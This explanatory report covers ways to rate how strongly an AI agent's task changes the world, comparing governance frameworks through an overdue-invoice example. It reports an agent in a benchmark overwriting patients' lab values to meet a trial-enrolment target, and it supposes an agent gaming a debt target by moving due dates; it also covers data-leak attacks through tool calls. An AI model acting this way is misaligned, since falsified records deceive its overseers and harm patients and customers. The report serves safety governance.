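# Rating how strongly an AI task is coupled to the world

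## What it means for an AI task to be coupled to the world

A task's coupling to the world is how much, how directly and for how long carrying it out changes things outside the AI system. Much of the work that companies and public bodies now give AI systems produces text for a person to read, such as a summary, a legal analysis or a proof, but some of it results in a payment, a cancelled booking or a new entry in a customer database. Researchers and regulators have mostly rated the parts of coupling under separate names, such as reversibility or autonomy, and their frameworks differ in which parts they include.

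### From an answer to a standing duty

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office, software and research work, sorts the results of that work into five kinds. The simplest is an answer, followed by an artifact, such as a document or a spreadsheet; a state change, such as an updated record or a sent message; a process that the system carries through its stages and approvals; and a condition that it maintains over an agreed period. The survey illustrates the step from information to action with the example of a wrong figure in a report. A system asked why the figure is wrong is finished once it has explained the error, but one asked to correct the figure must change the entry in the workbook and check that the change took effect.

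The order is only a rough guide to coupling. A report that a ministry acts on may eventually have a larger effect than updating a thousand records, even though that effect comes through people who read the report first.

Developers usually call a system an agent once it starts to act, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own steps and tool use. For rating tasks, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. A tool is an outside function that the system can use, and a tool call is one use of it. Reading a file and sending an email are both tool calls and may take the same amount of code, but only sending the email changes anything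 for someone else.

Tasks also differ in what counts as finished. An output-specified task ends when the system delivers a described product, such as a report or a proof, while an outcome-specified task ends when the world reaches a certain state, such as lower overdue debt. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants in a simulated daily life, is close to the outcome-specified end because it scores the final state of bookings, orders and ledgers, along with the files and messages the assistant produced during the run.

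How a task ends is separate from how much it changes the world. Xu and colleagues describe a phone-messaging test in which the agent succeeds when the phone's database holds the right message to the right number. The agent has acted, but its success doesn't depend on whether the recipient acts on the message. Conversely, an agent told to make a program pass its tests on a sealed-off computer has an outcome to reach but can change almost nothing outside that computer.

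### One company, three versions of a task

Suppose a company has 4,000 overdue invoices and an agent that can handle 100 a day. The company could set up the work in three ways.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Draft a reminder letter for each invoice | Send the reminders and grant payment extensions | Cut overdue debt by 20% this quarter |
| What the agent can do | Write drafts | Send letters; grant extensions up to $500 | Use mail, the ledger and the phone; refer debts to a collector |
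| Where a person comes in | A clerk reviews and sends every letter | A clerk approves extensions above $500 | The instruction names no approval step |
| The task ends when | The clerk has the drafts | The letters have gone out and the extensions are settled | Overdue debt is 20% lower |

At 100 letters a day, the agent gets through the backlog in 40 working days, so within a quarter it can finish and start again on the invoices still unpaid. In version A, the pace depends on the clerk, who needs three hours and twenty minutes a day to review the letters at two minutes each and may begin to skim under that load.

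Version B is still largely output-specified, since nobody has told the agent to make customers pay. But its $500 limit applies to each extension, so extending every invoice by that amount would defer $2 million without a clerk approving any of it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, study how amounts add up in the same way in a simulated customer service department. Five service roles, including support, billing and retention, can each pay a customer compensation within a local limit. Together the payments can exceed the company's overall cap even though each one stays within its limit and the customer's case closes as a success. Version B has only one agent and the simulation has several, but in both cases a limit on each decision fails to limit the total.

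Version C is outcome-specified, and the outcome is a number that falls when customers pay. The number also falls when someone moves the due dates in the ledger, which the agent can access. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested models in similar situations in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial from a database in which only 30 of 55 qualified. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 records as probable data entry errors and overwrote their laboratory values with qualifying figures.

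### Why rate tasks at all

An organisation with many possible uses for agents must decide which tasks to hand over and with what safeguards. Having a person watch everything soon becomes impractical. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, makes this point in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents. It advises companies to assess each use before they build it, and adds that some uses are better left to ordinary software that follows fixed rules.

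The guide describes how Dayos, a Singapore company, put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now closes password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. It does not handle security changes or releases of new software to live systems, which are among the riskiest 10%. The case shows how a company can turn ratings into permissions, but it is weak evidence that the ratings were right because it includes no error counts from before and after the agent was introduced.

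Ratings also bear on an older dispute about whether people can keep very capable AI to bounded tasks, or whether the work they most want from it requires a system that steers the world towards an outcome. LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry credits Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, with the term "tool AI" and the example of a map program that plots a route but leaves the driving to the user. The engineer Eric Drexler defends a related view. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources", and in *The Resource Frame* (2026) he argues that people can limit a system's authority and resources without limiting its capability. He holds that he needs only one workable way to build such systems, whereas his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous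 agent. Nate Soares disagrees in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He argues that because the world is large and keeps upsetting plans, a system that succeeds at long tasks must keep turning back towards its target despite obstacles. He calls this persistence "wanting". Paul Christiano objected that a system can work out the best action towards one goal when asked, then do the same for a different goal at the next prompt. People could then control what it pursues, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on their being unable to do so.

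Soares started from the observation that AI was poor at long tasks. That has changed. Xu and colleagues describe coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code as supporting work that lasts several days, given suitable orchestration. The dispute continues because the two sides disagree about what such success implies. Drexler's argument also leaves a practical gap, since companies may not choose a bounded design even if one exists. A commenter on Soares's post expects harder problems to create pressure to give systems more freedom to act.

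Rating tasks can help show how much valuable work stays bounded when judged task by task, though it cannot settle what goes on inside a system. The bounded approach gives up little if many demanding tasks resemble version A, but a great deal if most of the value lies in tasks like version C. Ratings would show where the boundary between bounded and unbounded tasks lies, if there is one.

### Coupling is neither capability nor risk

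A task's coupling to the world is how much the task can change outside the system, which is separate from the capability needed to do it. Proving a hard theorem takes great capability but changes almost nothing outside the system, while sending the same demand for payment to 4,000 people affects many people and takes only a mailing program. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish a task's difficulty from when responsibility for it ends. Answering a question can take harder reasoning than submitting a form for approval, but responsibility for the form continues after it is submitted, whereas the answer is finished once delivered. Keeping an online service within its operating limits may need only a short run each week, but the responsibility lasts all quarter.

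Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Coupling affects risk mostly by setting how much damage a mistake can do, but risk also depends on other things, including which model does the task. Li and colleagues' benchmark put twelve models through the same 40 scenarios with the same files, tools and rules. Every model could change the same things, so a rating of the tasks alone would have been the same for all of them. Yet the share of runs in which the agent deliberately broke a rule ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

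Low coupling does not guarantee low risk either. A medical summary can do serious harm if a hurried doctor trusts it, even though the system only produced text. In version A, a wrong account number in the letter template could reach thousands of customers if the clerk has stopped reading closely.

### The six dimensions

Six properties of a task, or of the way an organisation sets it up, make up coupling as the term is used here.

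- Action channels are the routes by which the system can affect something outside itself, such as a mail account or a payment system.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions take effect without a person in between.
- Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action's effects or make them good, and at what cost.
- Underspecification is the degree to which the instructions leave open how to reach the goal.
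- Evaluation delay is the time between an action and the moment someone can tell whether it was a good one.
- Autonomy level is a step on a scale of how independently of people the system works.

The terms directness of impact and underspecification come from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which uses them to describe agency in software. The paper warns that autonomy on its own can mislead. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product on the line. The paper also notes that autonomy overlaps heavily with directness of impact, so a rater who scores both may count one fact twice.

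Underspecification is easy to miss because a short instruction can look complete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the request exactly will charge customers twice. The paper also reports that in 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary.

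### What makes a rating worth having

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same thing the same rating. If two managers read the description of version B and one rates its coupling low while the other rates it high, the safeguards will depend on who did the rating.

Predictive validity is how well a rating made beforehand forecasts the harm that later occurs. Raters can agree perfectly and still forecast nothing, as might happen if they scored tasks by the number of words in the instruction. But ratings on which people disagree widely can hardly forecast well, which is a reason to check agreement first.

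Li and colleagues have good evidence of the first property. They had four language models judge each finished run, and at least three of the four agreed in 96.5% of runs on whether the agent had committed a deliberate violation. They don't claim the second property, and they state that their benchmark cannot estimate how often such incidents happen in real deployments. Their judges also had an easier job than someone who rates version C before the quarter begins, because they could read what the agent had done, while that rater has only the instruction and the list of tools.

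## Choosing what to rate and which framework to use

A rater first has to decide whether to rate the model, the system a company has built around it, the business use of that system, a task, or a single tool call with its arguments (the details the agent fills in, such as an address or an amount). Published frameworks differ in this choice, and the same invoice work can look harmless or serious depending on which of these is rated.

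### From the model down to the single call

The same model could run all three versions of the invoice work, so rating the model alone would not distinguish them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore rate an agent together with its tools and surroundings, and expect one model's profile to "vary hugely" with both. For instance, they profile Claude 3.5 with tool use.

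Rating the deployed system does separate the versions, because the agent in version A can only write drafts while the one in version C can use mail, the ledger and the phone. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) rate deployed systems in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* and tell users to reassess a system whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. The drawback is that the system gets one rating for everything it does. If the company gave version A's agent a mail account for an unrelated job, the system's rating would rise even though the clerk still reviewed and sent every reminder.

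IMDA rates the use case, which includes the business setting. Its guide contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions, where an error does real damage, with one that summarises internal meetings. This works only if the rater describes the use in enough detail. "Chasing overdue invoices" covers all three versions, so a rater who wrote only that would have to give them the same rating.

The task, meaning an instruction plus the tools and approvals that come with it, is the best unit to rate when deciding which work to hand over. But a task can contain very different actions. In version B, looking up a balance changes nothing, while nobody can recall a letter once the customer has read it. Raters who want to capture that difference have to rate each tool call separately.

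*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates each tool call together with its arguments, on a scale from R0, for a call with no effect, to R4, for an irreversible one. The arguments are included because the tool's name is not enough to rate a call. In the paper's review of ratings, a suggested R0 for a browser's search tool had overlooked an option that names an output file. In the invoice work, an email to the clerk and an email to a customer use the same tool and differ only in the address.

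### How harmless calls add up to a disclosure

Reading the ledger changes nothing, and the company wants the agent to send reminders. But an agent that can do both can also send one customer's balance to another customer, or the whole ledger to a stranger who asks convincingly. A rater who scores the two calls separately will miss this risk, just as a limit on each extension doesn't limit the total in version B.

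OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, builds its scoring system AIVSS (version 0.8, 2026) around combinations of this kind. Its example is a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw's severity is high, at 8.0 out of 10. The same flaw is critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

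Waghmare and Sufi handle the problem by tracking the session. Once the agent has read data, their guard raises to R4 any later call that could carry data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. The guard would have paused that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have paused it in 18.

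All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard's result fell back to 18. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. The evidence is thin, since all the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody was there to approve or refuse anything. Still, it gives a rater a good reason to check calls that look like pure reading.

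Rating each call also has a drawback in the invoice work. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to an outsider as R4, and by default their software asks a person before any R4 call. All 100 letters a day would wait for approval, so version B would become version A again. R4 is the correct rating for each letter, but it doesn't help a manager tell an ordinary reminder from a leak.

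*Revisable by Design* (2026) offers a way to get from ratings of individual calls to a rating of the whole task. It puts each action in a reversibility class, then defines a "reversibility ratio" for the task, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the available tools and is known before the agent starts. A rater who uses such a number should keep the list of actions next to it, because one leak can matter more than any number of harmless lookups. The rater can also use the list to look for pairs of calls that together open a route neither opens alone.

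### Four characteristics of an agentic system

Chan and colleagues rate algorithmic systems and deliberately don't separate agents from other software. They consider a system more agentic the more it shows four characteristics, especially in combination. Two of these, underspecification and directness of impact, are already among the six dimensions of coupling. The third is goal-directedness, the degree to which the system acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The fourth is long-term planning, the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

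The paper illustrates the idea with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type queries, read papers, go through bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and then searches the related work. WebGPT, an early web-browsing model from OpenAI, could do this to some extent. With such a system, the user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant and may not be able to.

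In this example, agency increases without a matching increase in coupling. The second system makes many choices that the user used to make, so underspecification goes up, but the work still ends in a document that someone reads before anything else happens. Goal-directedness and long-term planning are also hard to use for rating a task in advance, because they describe how a system behaves, and the rater may have only an instruction and a list of tools. Underspecification needs adapting too, because Chan and colleagues define it by what a system can manage without detailed directions, while someone rating version C needs to know what this particular instruction leaves open.

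Chan and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy out of their four characteristics because they think it mixes directness of impact, its closest match, with parts of the other three. They conclude that the factory robots in their example are autonomous but lack agency.

The welding robot example doesn't fit the paper's four characteristics of agency as neatly as the paper suggests. The robot acts on a car body with nobody in between, which is about as direct as an impact can be. Its agency seems low for two other reasons. Engineers have specified its movements, so it rates low on underspecification, and it can't affect anything beyond the car body. The four characteristics don't cover the second reason because none of them measures reach.

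Other frameworks account for how much a system can touch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. They say it has high autonomy but low agency, because it can do so little with that tool. IMDA similarly separates an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and how involved people are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate reach as part of "efficacy". In these frameworks, how much a system can touch and how closely people supervise it can vary independently, so a rater needs a separate score for each.

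Chan and colleagues support their characteristics with arguments and examples but do not test whether the characteristics predict harm. This is normal for the field. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched for peer-reviewed work on governing agentic AI and kept 21 papers, including Chan and colleagues' paper. They label only one as empirical, a study of what practitioners think about governing agents in business processes.

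### Eleven characteristics of a task

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero list eleven characteristics of a task that a person or an AI system should consider before handing it to someone else. These apply to the invoices as follows.

- Complexity is how difficult the task is, which often goes with the number of steps and the reasoning it takes. Writing a reminder is simple, and working out how to cut debt by 20% is not.
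- Criticality is how important the task is and how bad a failure would be. A company that needs the money to pay wages would rate version C high.
- Uncertainty is how unclear the surroundings, the inputs or the chance of success are. In version C, nobody knows at the start which customers are able to pay.
- Duration is how long the work should take, from an instant to several weeks. The backlog alone takes 40 working days.
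- Cost is what the work uses up in money or computing, including fees and energy.
- Resource requirements are the computing, tools, data access and human skills that the task needs. Version C needs far more of these than version A.
- Constraints are the operational, ethical or legal limits on how to do the work, such as the law on debt collection.
- Verifiability is how hard and how expensive it is to check the result. Mathematical proofs are easy to check in this sense, and open-ended research is hard.
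- Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is the standard reversible case, and sending it to an outsider the irreversible one.
- Contextuality is how much outside information the task needs and how sensitive it is. A letter that takes account of a customer's payment history needs more than a standard reminder.
- Subjectivity is how far success is a matter of preference. A 20% fall in debt is a fact, but people can disagree about whether a letter is polite.

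Tomašev and colleagues treat three further matters as separate from the task: how finely the instruction divides the work, how much autonomy it grants, and whether monitoring is continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. The separation is useful because the person delegating can choose these three freely, while the nature of the work mostly fixes the task's other properties. That person can sometimes change those properties too. For example, a company could make its letters partly reversible by holding them in an outbox for an hour.

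Of the eleven, verifiability needs the most care. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an easily checked task can be delegated with little trust, since a check will reveal bad work. That reasoning makes version C look safer than it is. Anyone can read the amount of overdue debt from the ledger, but the amount also falls when someone moves the due dates, so finding out whether customers have paid requires looking at the bank account. Verifiability also leaves out how long it takes before a check is possible. The check in version C takes almost no effort, but nobody can make it until the quarter is over.

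The list has no levels or scoring rule, so two managers could agree that version B is "partly reversible" and mean quite different things. The list works best as a checklist for making sure that a task description leaves out nothing important.

### Eight frameworks compared

The table sets the main frameworks against the six dimensions of coupling.

| Framework | Unit | What it rates | What it leaves out of the six | Scale | Purpose |
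|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Algorithmic system | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Action channels, reversibility, evaluation delay; autonomy only by way of directness | Degrees, no levels | Anticipating harms |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Agent with its tools and environment | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Evaluation delay; reversibility and underspecification only in passing | Levels up to 5 | Profiles of agents for governance |
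| Feng and colleagues | Agent as its developers design it | Autonomy, by the role left to the user | The other five | Levels 1 to 5 | Design decisions and certificates |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Task | The eleven characteristics above | Directness, evaluation delay; autonomy is a separate axis | None | Deciding how to delegate |
| IMDA | Use case | Ten factors, including data access, scope of actions, reversibility and autonomy | Evaluation delay | Contrasting examples, no levels | Deciding whether to use an agent, and within what limits |
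| ARC, by Liu and colleagues | Agent system | Twelve dimensions, including action authority, system reach, reversibility and ways for data to leave | Underspecification, evaluation delay | 1 to 3 on each dimension | Risk tiers with matching controls |
| AIVSS, by OWASP | Vulnerability in an agent | Ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and self-modification | Reversibility, underspecification, evaluation delay | 0, 0.5 or 1 on each factor | Ranking flaws for repair |
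| Reversibility Classes, by Waghmare and Sufi | Tool call with its arguments | Reversibility, including disclosure | The other five | R0 to R4 | Deciding which calls need approval |

None of the eight frameworks rates evaluation delay, which is the most consistent gap among them. ARC has a dimension called "temporal coupling", but it rates whether actions stand alone, form chains or feed back into one another. One likely reason is that most of these frameworks cover the agent and its tools, while the delay depends on the people on the receiving end. In the invoice example, the company can stop after about 100 badly worded letters if complaints arrive the next morning, but every customer in the backlog will have received one if the first sign is a fall in orders at the end of the quarter.

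Reversibility is better covered, with four of the eight frameworks rating it directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention it as a possible addition to their efficacy scale. AIVSS has no factor for it, so an agent with broad powers over a file store that keeps every earlier version can get the same score for its tools as one with broad powers over a payment system. That may be tolerable for a security team deciding which flaw to repair first, but anyone using AIVSS to choose tasks would have to rate reversibility separately.

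Six of the frameworks rate autonomy, but they define it differently. Feng and colleagues define it as how far developers design the agent to work without its user. AIVSS rates whether the agent can commit actions without a human co-signing them, which is close to directness of impact. IMDA's risk factor is whether the agent follows a set procedure or defines the workflow itself, which is closer to underspecification. Version B could score high on the AIVSS factor, because no one sees its letters before they go out, and low on IMDA's if the company has written down exactly when to send which letter. An autonomy score is therefore of little use unless the framework is named.

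Lassiter and Bent sort the same criteria differently in their compendium, grouping measures of AI agents under environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and temporal coherence, which means staying logically consistent across memory, context and intent. They put Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity under goal-directed behavior and generality under learning and adaptation. Under autonomy, they distinguish scales based on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent.

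The compendium is a good source of measures for how well an agent works, but a much poorer one for coupling. Its heading for environmental interaction covers navigation, tool use, consistency and robustness, which concern the agent's skill in its environment more than the changes it leaves there. One of its time measures, "decision turnaround time", runs from the start of a task to its completion. For a reminder letter, that period ends when the letter is sent, which is when evaluation delay begins. Lassiter and Bent also point out a weakness in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of generality, which depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered but include no criteria for mastery.

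The choice of framework depends on the decision the rating has to support. A developer deciding when an agent should stop and ask can use Feng and colleagues' levels, and an engineer setting permissions needs ratings of individual calls. For the manager choosing between the three versions of the invoice work, IMDA's factors are probably the best starting point, because they cover most of the six dimensions and IMDA wrote them for companies that have not yet built anything. The manager would have to describe each version as a separate use case, with its tools and approvals, and add a rating for evaluation delay. Since IMDA gives examples instead of levels, the manager would also have to borrow or write a scale for each factor.

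## Listing the actions a task allows and who must approve them

An agent normally acts through accounts, tools and permissions that someone has given it. The rater starts the list of action channels from these, since the instruction may mention none of them. In version C of the invoice work, for example, the instruction contains only a target for overdue debt. For each channel, the rater then has to find out who, if anyone, can stop an action before it takes effect.

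### What to record for each channel

The rater needs to know which system a channel connects to, whether the agent can change anything there or only read data, and how much a single tool can do.

An agent's account settings are a better guide than written policy to whether it can read or write. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard description for agents in banks, insurers and similar firms. It gives the example of a policy that allows read-only access while the agent's login still permits changes. A basic description would record the conflict, and a more thorough one would include a test of what the login actually allows.

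Tools vary widely in how much they can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates narrow tools, which work in a constrained setting such as one company's payment service, from general ones, such as a web browser or a tool that runs any code. The use and danger of a narrow tool for transferring cryptocurrency are obvious, while a browser can do most of what a person could do on any website where the agent can log in.

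General tools also make a channel hard to close. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach the files in a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has an access key. Similarly, removing the ledger tool from version C's agent changes very little if the agent still has a browser logged in to the accounting system. It is safer to list the systems an agent can reach before listing its tools.

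### The efficacy scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's reach by combining how much it can change with the kind of environment it works in. The agent may only observe, or its impact may be constrained (local and temporary), intermediate (lasting and affecting several parts of a system), or comprehensive (approaching full control). The environment may be simulated (closed off and often resettable), mediated (the agent affects the real world only through people), or physical (the agent acts on tangible objects without anyone's help).

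| Level | Combinations | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example |
|---|---|---|
| E.0 | Observation only, in any environment | – |
| E.1 | Constrained impact, simulated | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| E.2 | Intermediate, simulated; constrained, mediated | ChatGPT-3.5 without tools |
| E.3 | Comprehensive, simulated; intermediate, mediated; constrained, physical | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
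| E.4 | Comprehensive, mediated; intermediate, physical | A Waymo driverless car |
| E.5 | Comprehensive, physical | A fully autonomous humanoid robot |

Raters can disagree about which degree applies. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say AlphaGo has completely mastered its game but place it at E.1 because it cannot change the rules. A rater who took "comprehensive" to mean control over the outcome would have given it E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 would separate the three degrees above observation. Calculating empowerment for the invoice agent, though, would require a model of how the ledger, the mail system and 4,000 customers respond to every possible action.

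Office work raises a bigger problem. A ledger entry fits none of the three environments, because it is not a tangible object but still takes effect without a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude with tools mainly in the mediated column, but note that it can also act more directly through other software. It seems more sensible to treat unassisted digital actions like physical ones, since persistence and the absence of a human intermediary are much of what sets the physical column apart. That reading raises versions B and C by one level each, so a rater should record which reading they used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as heuristics whose weights may need adjusting.

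### Twelve classes of action

The efficacy scale gives one level for everything an agent can do, while Hsu and colleagues sort the actions into twelve classes, from those with no side effects to those that extend the agent's own powers. The last column of the table below applies these classes to the invoice work.

| Class | Example in finance | Reversibility, as Hsu and colleagues grade it | Possible action in the invoice work |
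|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Not applicable | Look up a balance |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable | Estimate who will pay |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos | Fully reversible | Draft a reminder |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully reversible | Suggest an extension to a clerk |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, customer records | Reversible | Note a phone call in the customer's file |
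| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible | Close a disputed invoice |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Send a reminder |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible | Grant a small extension |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Refund an overpayment |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | None |
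| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | Give itself wider ledger access |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Pass on login credentials | Amplifying | Set up a second agent to make calls |

The class numbers are labels more than a scale. Hsu and colleagues grade A7 as harder to reverse than A8, for example, so averaging the numbers makes no sense. They ask for explicit lists of the classes an agent may use and the classes it may not. The second list is particularly useful for version C, whose instruction forbids nothing.

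The rater should keep the concrete action next to its class, because the class alone can hide what matters about the action. Referring a debt to a collector and sending a polite reminder are both A7, though the customer will see them very differently. Moving a due date probably counts as A5, which is reversible and sounds harmless, but it could fake the result in version C.

### Channels that are easy to miss

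A search query sends information to whoever runs the search engine. If version C's agent looks up whether a named bakery that owes $3,200 is insolvent, it has told an outside company about the bakery's debts. A search tool that works outside the company should therefore be listed twice, once for the information it brings in and once for the information it sends out. Both classifications treat search as reading. Stein counts internet search among the tools for perceiving, and Hsu and colleagues leave leaks and theft of data out of what they grade under A1.

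Text can also affect the world through its readers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2, even though it had no tools, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. Someone may read the text long after it was written. If the invoice agent writes "unwilling to pay" in a customer's file, a colleague who has never heard of the agent might refuse that customer's next order months later. For every text the agent produces, the list should include who reads it and what they are likely to do with it.

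Some channels include others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents' access to computer files, gives the example of a command to run a file named setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. If the agent can call on a second agent, Hsu and colleagues also include the actions the second agent may take on the first one's behalf.

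The finished work won't reveal every channel through which a task affects the world. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding agent can delete data by running a command or expose a password by reading a file, and the code it delivers may show no sign of either.

### The tools that developers give agents

Stein's study shows which channels developers have been opening. It covers tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. In MCP, a small program called a server bundles one or more tools. Stein collected candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Filtering, done partly with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

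The same model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools plan, calculate or manage memory, and action tools directly change something outside the model, such as a file, a mailbox or the position of a drone. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning then labelled 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on these three classes 81% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with it on whether tools were narrow or general 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3.

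Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Perception tools made up 51% of published tools but 32% of downloads, reasoning tools 13% and 3%, and action tools 36% and 65%. Over the 16 months, the action share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads of perception and reasoning tools also grew, even as their share fell, because total downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026.

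The rise in action tools came at first from tools for particular programs, and later more from tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads, although this trend is based on the weaker classification.

The download figures have other weaknesses. A download may be only a trial installation, but Stein has to count it as one use of every tool on the server. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers account for 79% of all downloads, so mislabeling a popular server could shift the result. About 90% of downloads were of servers mainly for software and other IT work, and running code counts as an action even in a sealed-off test environment. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, but it provides little evidence of how far those changes reach.

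For payments, Stein uses a finer scale that a rater could borrow:

- 0 for a server that has nothing to do with payments
- 1 for one that only reads payment information
- 2 for one that creates a payment request or link
- 3 for one that pays through an outside processor such as PayPal
- 4 for one that pays directly, as with cryptocurrency

An agent that puts a payment link in a reminder letter would be rated 2. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

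### When a person in between counts

Directness depends on whether anyone stands between the agent's action and its effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of a mediated environment requires "human interpretation, decision-making, or action", which is too broad because any one of the three is enough. A clerk who presses "send" on a hundred unread letters meets it by acting, and a customer who pays a wrong bill meets it by interpreting the bill and deciding to pay. Neither has checked anything, and the customer is the person the check should protect.

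In a rating of directness, a person should count only if they could have stopped the effect and had what they needed to decide. The action has to wait for their answer, and they have to see what will change, which may not be clear from a line of code. They also need enough time and knowledge to judge the action, and the freedom to refuse it. When an agent needs approval for every material action, Hsu and colleagues require the software to show the approver the specific record or other resource that the action will affect.

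Watching an agent and interrupting it is a weaker form of control than approving its actions beforehand. If someone notices a badly worded reminder after the agent has sent 30 of the day's 100 letters, they can stop the other 70, but 30 customers have already received theirs. Feng and colleagues treat approving and observing as separate user roles, each with its own autonomy level. An action that goes ahead unless someone interrupts it is rated as direct.

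Hsu and colleagues also want proof that approvers really review the proposals. They check the logs for how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They suggest planting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers catch. If the logs show that people accept everything without thinking, Hsu and colleagues rate the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

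### How approval becomes a formality

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents often ask permission to run a command or open a file. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For each type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools, through which data can leave.

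Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to say they often approved at least one type of action without much scrutiny (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). The habit was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). Wu and colleagues found the same gap after allowing for how much and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate this habit.

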